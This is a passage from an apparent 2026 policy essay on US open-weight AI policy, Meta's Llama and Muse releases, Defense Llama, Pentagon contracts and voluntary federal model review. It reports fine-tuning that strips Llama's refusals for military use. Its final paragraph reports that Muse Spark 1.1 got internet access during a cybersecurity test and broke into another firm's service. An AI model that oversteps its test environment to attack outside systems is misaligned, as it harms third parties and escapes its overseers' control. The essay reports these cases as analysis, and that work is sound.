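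A restriction on American releases would be closer to what McCaul wanted. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* opposes a proposal of this kind, without naming who made it, arguing that it would push the world towards Chinese open models and probably wouldn't slow China down. According to the essay, export controls can gain time but can't determine who leads in AI.

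The administration's main step that summer, after an executive order of 3 June, was a framework for voluntary government review of advanced models before release, which exempted open-weight models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that on 4 August officials told companies they were considering including open models in the review. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) pointed out that the exemption covers the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

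Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that reviews have no force unless the government can ban a model that fails. Before release, while the weights are still on an American company's servers, the government can impose a ban by telling the company not to publish them. The usual objection, that a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, is much stronger after release, because published weights spread around the world in minutes.

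### Anthropic's position

OpenAI and Anthropic had both been warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, said extra scrutiny could entrench the largest companies. Anthropic had not signed the July letter defending open weights, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

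Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or severe repression. He argues that this danger exists whether or not the government publishes its weights. The most dangerous model, he writes, might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

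Amodei also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk of such attacks, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

Amodei instead proposes that the United States stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and crack down on smuggling; act against industrial-scale distillation; and require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He thinks distillation can bring China "within a few months" of the United States, though not level with it. If so, acting against distillation and keeping models closed depend on each other, because there is little point in stopping a rival from training on a model's answers if it can download the weights.

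Foundation Capital says that Anthropic's requests "amount to something close" to a ban. That is an exaggeration for most open models, because Amodei would exempt less capable ones, including those from start-ups and universities, but it could be true for a leading model. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so a proper test has to measure what the model can do without them, and the model might fail even if it would pass as a closed product. Amodei replies that testing should settle the matter and that new training methods may make open models safer.

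Anthropic sells access to closed models, so stricter rules for open ones would probably help it. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers.

The tests would also have to apply in China. Amodei thinks this may be possible, at least for biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) gives this some support. Cheung and Wang see Beijing moving towards security reviews for its most advanced models while releasing basic ones freely. But Beijing would review models for its own security, and might keep the most sensitive ones for its own use.

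### Where controls can still work

William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), doubts that anyone can keep China from learning about new AI developments. He told Reuters that the best Chinese and American AI scientists work together too much for that. His argument is a good reason to expect Chinese laboratories to learn American methods, but it applies less well to model weights, because a laboratory that knows exactly how Americans trained a model still needs the chips to repeat the training.

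Khawam thinks export controls can still work, but only "at the right chokepoints". Chips are the obvious one. Another is a finished model that its developer has not yet released. At that stage, the government needs to deal with only one company.

However, Washington can stop only American releases, and Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models in September 2026 were Chinese. Stopping the release of a model at the American frontier could gain months, but the United States has too few open models at that level, as Foundation Capital complains.

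## What US defense and American leadership gained

In 2024 Meta promised that Llama would help defend the United States and that open release would keep the country ahead of China. American forces got a version of Llama, but there is little public evidence of how much it helped them, and the Pentagon gave its main contracts for advanced AI to companies that sell closed models. In late 2026 the best models were still American, but they were closed, and the leading open models were Chinese.

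### The exception of 4 November 2024

Llama's acceptable-use policy banned military use by the Pentagon as well as the PLA. Meta left the policy as written but made an exception for US agencies working on defense and national security and for the companies that support them.

Clegg named fourteen partners that would bring Llama to the government. Five were defense contractors (Anduril, Leidos, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Scale AI), three were consulting firms (Accenture Federal Services, Booz Allen and Deloitte), and six were sellers of cloud services and software (Amazon Web Services, Databricks, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Snowflake). Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. Lockheed Martin used it to write code, analyse data and improve business processes. Scale AI was fine-tuning it to help plan operations and identify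 adversaries' vulnerabilities. Amazon and Microsoft hosted the models on secure clouds.

Meta also extended the exception to similar agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance. NDTV reported that Israel was not on the list and that Meta would have no say in how the agencies used Llama. A spokesperson said the countries themselves were responsible for using AI ethically and lawfully.

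The announcement came three days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT. The report heightened Meta executives' existing fears that governments would regulate open models harshly, according to two people with knowledge of the company who spoke to the Deccan Herald's source for the story. It may have affected the timing of the announcement, but Meta's plan to open Llama to the Pentagon was older. On an earnings call on 30 October, before the report, Zuckerberg had told investors that he wanted federal agencies to take up Llama, as NDTV noted, and Scale AI already had a military version running.

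### Defense Llama

Scale AI's Defense Llama is the best-documented American military use of Llama. Scale AI was a defense contractor, and Meta was one of its investors (Fortune, 2024). Scale AI's *Defense Llama* describes the model as a collaboration with Meta and defense experts.

Scale AI started from Llama 3 because ordinary commercial models kept refusing military questions, even on classified networks with approved users. Dan Tadross, who ran the company's federal work, gave the example of an officer in an exercise who gets the answer, "You should seek a diplomatic solution." The engineers fine-tuned Llama on military doctrine, the law of war and Pentagon policy. They then used examples of preferred answers based on the intelligence agencies' style guides to make its tone less chatty. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024)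 describes a demonstration in which Defense Llama answered questions about choosing a munition and about Iranian tactics, while another commercial model refused both.

Critics of open release worry that anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's refusals. Scale AI did this for a customer Meta approved of. The ability to remove refusals is a benefit of open weights for an army, but it is hard to limit that benefit to one country's army.

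Tadross told DefenseScoop that some users in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or field, already had the model on certain networks. He would not say which networks or units. A spokesperson added that Defense Llama was "available for integration" into command systems and intelligence tools. This describes possible uses, and there is much less evidence about how customers actually used the model.

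In the only outside check of its advice, The Intercept (2024) showed munitions experts an exchange from Scale AI's website, which they thought useless. A user had asked which guided bombs an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building while limiting harm nearby, and the model suggested three, weighing from 500 to 2,000 pounds. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb-disposal technician, pointed out that the United States has no 500-pound bomb of the penetrating kind the answer described. Wes Bryant, a retired Air Force targeting officer, said anyone who proposed choosing weapons this way would be "laughed out of the room". The experts also objected to the question, because it fixed the type of weapon in advance and gave no information about the building except its material.

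Scale AI replied that the image was only marketing and that it was "ridiculous" to treat it as the deployed model's output. That is a fair point, since one advertisement is not a test of the model. But Scale AI chose the example, and it did not answer when The Intercept asked whether the military used Defense Llama as shown. It later added the caption "for demo purposes only". Meta declined to comment.

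The public evidence for Defense Llama is about as limited as the evidence for ChatBIT. In both cases, a team fine-tuned a Llama model for military work and published an example it had chosen, though only ChatBIT's team also published scores. No one outside those teams has measured whether either model improved analysts' or planners' decisions.

### Allies, headsets and the large contracts

In September 2025, Meta extended its permission for defense use of Llama to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and European Union institutions. That month, the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the US government, cleared Llama for use across federal agencies. Because Llama was free, the main benefit to agencies was that they no longer had to work out approval individually. Neither announcement is evidence that anyone used the model.

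In May 2025 Meta and the weapons maker Anduril announced that they would build headsets to show soldiers battlefield information. This involved Meta more closely in military work than letting contractors download a model did, but it is weak support for open weights, because Meta mainly contributed its experience with virtual and augmented reality, and a company could also put a closed model in a headset.

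The Pentagon's larger purchases went to Meta's competitors. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose leading models were all closed. That December it launched GenAI.mil, a chatbot service for its staff, starting with Google's Gemini. Contract values understate the use of a free model, because an agency can run Llama without paying Meta. Still, the contracts show that the Pentagon was willing to depend on closed models for advanced work, and that their developers were willing to supply them.

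The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 supports Meta's case better than anything Scale AI published. According to The Nation, Anthropic refused to drop certain safeguards on its model Claude, so the Pentagon ended the contract and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The armed forces reportedly still used Claude to identify targets in Iran. According to an interview on Science Friday, they did so within hours of the designation, because they had come to rely on the model and had given themselves six months to phase it out.

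Once an army holds a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw the model or insist on conditions. Whether that is desirable depends on what one thinks of the safeguards. Anthropic's refusal limited military use in a way that Meta could not have done after handing over Llama. But the Pentagon did not respond by moving to Llama. OpenAI agreed to supply closed models for classified networks instead, which suggests that the Pentagon cared more about a model's quality than about holding its weights.

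### Users who did not sign up for military work

Zena Assaad, an engineer at the Australian National University, objected that Meta's decision to let military agencies use Llama drew ordinary people into military projects. Assaad (2024) points out in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* that Llama powered AI tools in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. AI companies often train on what their users type, so people asking for a caption might be helping to improve a model that an army will later use, mostly without knowing it. Outside developers who improve open models are in a similar position.

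The objection was weaker for the model the Pentagon had in 2024 than for its successor. In its model card for Llama 3, the basis of Defense Llama, Meta said that the training data included no Meta user data. In the card for Llama 4, Meta said it had trained the model on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's conversations with its assistant. New user data does not automatically change weights that an army has already downloaded, but a user's posts can be used to train the next version.

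Meta said these military uses were "responsible and ethical" and supported American security and prosperity. This defends the uses but does not address consent, since a person might accept this defense and still want to be asked. Meta could reply that any public text can end up in a military model, whoever trains it. That is true, and it means the problem extends beyond Llama.

Assaad also argued that open models create a security problem for the armed forces because adversaries can study them in detail. A Chinese laboratory could look for inputs that mislead Llama 3 and might also mislead Defense Llama. Fine-tuning would prevent some of these attacks but probably not all. Scale AI kept Defense Llama on controlled government systems, so an adversary would have to work from Llama 3.

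### Llama 4 and the Chinese lead in open models

Zuckerberg wrongly predicted in July 2024 that Llama models would be the most advanced in the industry from 2025. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that ranking, and the version people could download ranked far lower. Meta also delayed Behemoth, the largest model in the series. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a "ground-up overhaul" of the company's AI work that had begun fourteen months earlier, in August 2025.

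That failure is mostly evidence about Meta. A company can train a disappointing model whether or not it publishes the weights, and another American developer could have taken Llama's place. Google, OpenAI and Nvidia did release open models, but Chinese companies released more and stronger ones. DeepSeek matched the best American models in January 2025, three months before Llama 4 came out.

Llama had a large head start, with more than 350 million downloads of Meta's models by August 2024. The China scholar Kyle Chan told a House committee that by April 2026 Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama in popularity, and Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, adds that developers were building more new models on Chinese models than on American ones. This is better evidence of which models are becoming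 a standard, because it counts people who did further work on a model, while automated systems can inflate download totals.

Clegg was right that open models would spread around the world and that China would compete to supply them. He hoped American companies would win that competition, but by these measures they were losing it. Clegg might have welcomed Chan's conclusion that the government should consider paying American companies to develop open models, since they can usually earn more by selling access.

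The United States kept its lead in AI capability. Chan estimated that the best Chinese models were several months or more behind the best American ones and attributed much of the gap to computing power. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. This lead came from closed models and large numbers of chips. Open release may have helped by training researchers and attracting developers, but it is hard to argue that it kept the country ahead.

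American companies have also been adopting the Chinese models. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said the company's customer-service agent relied heavily on Qwen because it was fast, capable and cheap. According to Chan, a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups were building on Chinese open models.

A company that has fine-tuned a model and tested its products with it may find the model hard to replace, which would strengthen Clegg's comparison with Linux and Android. But Airbnb chose Qwen for its price and quality, and a cheaper, better American model would give Airbnb the same reasons to switch.

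### What Meta opened and what it kept

Meta's releases from 2025 on alternate between open and closed.

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Open |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Open |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Open |

The closed Muse Spark was a departure from Meta's practice, but it was consistent with some of Zuckerberg's earlier statements. On a podcast in 2024, he said that it might not be safe to open a model after a significant change in what AI could do, according to *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025). In July 2025, he gave the "novel safety concerns" of superintelligence as the reason for choosing more carefully what to open.

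Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't ban military use. Llama's licence did, so Meta could call the PLA's use of Llama unauthorized, but it has much less ground to say the same about Glimmer. The change made little practical difference because Llama's ban had been nearly impossible to enforce in China.

Muse Spark Open is far larger, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model uses only 42 billion of them for each token, which makes it faster to run, although the machine must still hold them all in memory. Two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each can hold them if each parameter takes up about one byte, so a military laboratory could run the model without a data centre. The licence has "limited commercial terms", under which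 many developers, but evidently not all, can use the model for free.

Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It scored higher than several Western open models but lower than two Chinese ones, Z.ai's GLM 5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China*. Meta's description of it as the most capable American open model can still be true. The comparison with China matters more for Clegg's argument, because a developer in Jakarta or San Francisco can download any of these three models.

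Three days earlier, Meta had released the stronger Muse Wonder only through its API and its coding product, Muse Code. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta did not say at launch whether it would publish the weights. Alexandr Wang, who led AI at Meta and had run Scale AI when it built Defense Llama, later said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. In 2024, Meta had published the weights of its largest finished model, Llama 3.1 405B.

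Wang's explanation is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's argument that China would steal the weights anyway, because either closing Muse Wonder brings little security or the theft argument was too strong. Meta might say that the models of 2026 are more dangerous than those of 2024, so even a short delay is now worth having. That is reasonable, but critics of open release had been saying roughly the same thing. The commercial motive is evidence only about Meta.

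Wang also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and considers foreign adoption good, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). The hope for an American standard depends on foreign users, but seeking them means accepting that some may work for the PLA.

### The dispute over federal review

Meta was slower than its rivals to let the government examine its models. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with federal testers, and in May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements for national-security testing before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). On 23 June the New York Times reported that officials had been pressing Meta by email to do the same and that Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement. Meta told Reuters that it was working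 through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon" (*US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, 2026).

Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, described the reviews as voluntary, "at least in name". On 4 August, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others met at the White House and agreed to the administration's review framework, which lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework appears to cover only closed models. The White House had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

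Meta's delay fits poorly with its claim to be serving national security, but it isn't evidence against open weights, since the company's leading model at the time was closed. The framework's scope matters more because, if the accounts of it are right, the government could ask to examine Muse Wonder but had no such arrangement for Muse Spark Open, the one Meta can't correct or withdraw.

An incident that became public that same week shows why officials might have wanted one. Nolan, citing The Information, reports that during an outside company's cybersecurity test, Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access through a configuration mistake, found a flaw in another firm's service and broke in. Ten weeks later Meta published the weights of a model from the same family. Meta gave that model extra safety training, but users can undo it. The company also set the release thresholds, which may be sound,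 and judged for itself that the model met them.
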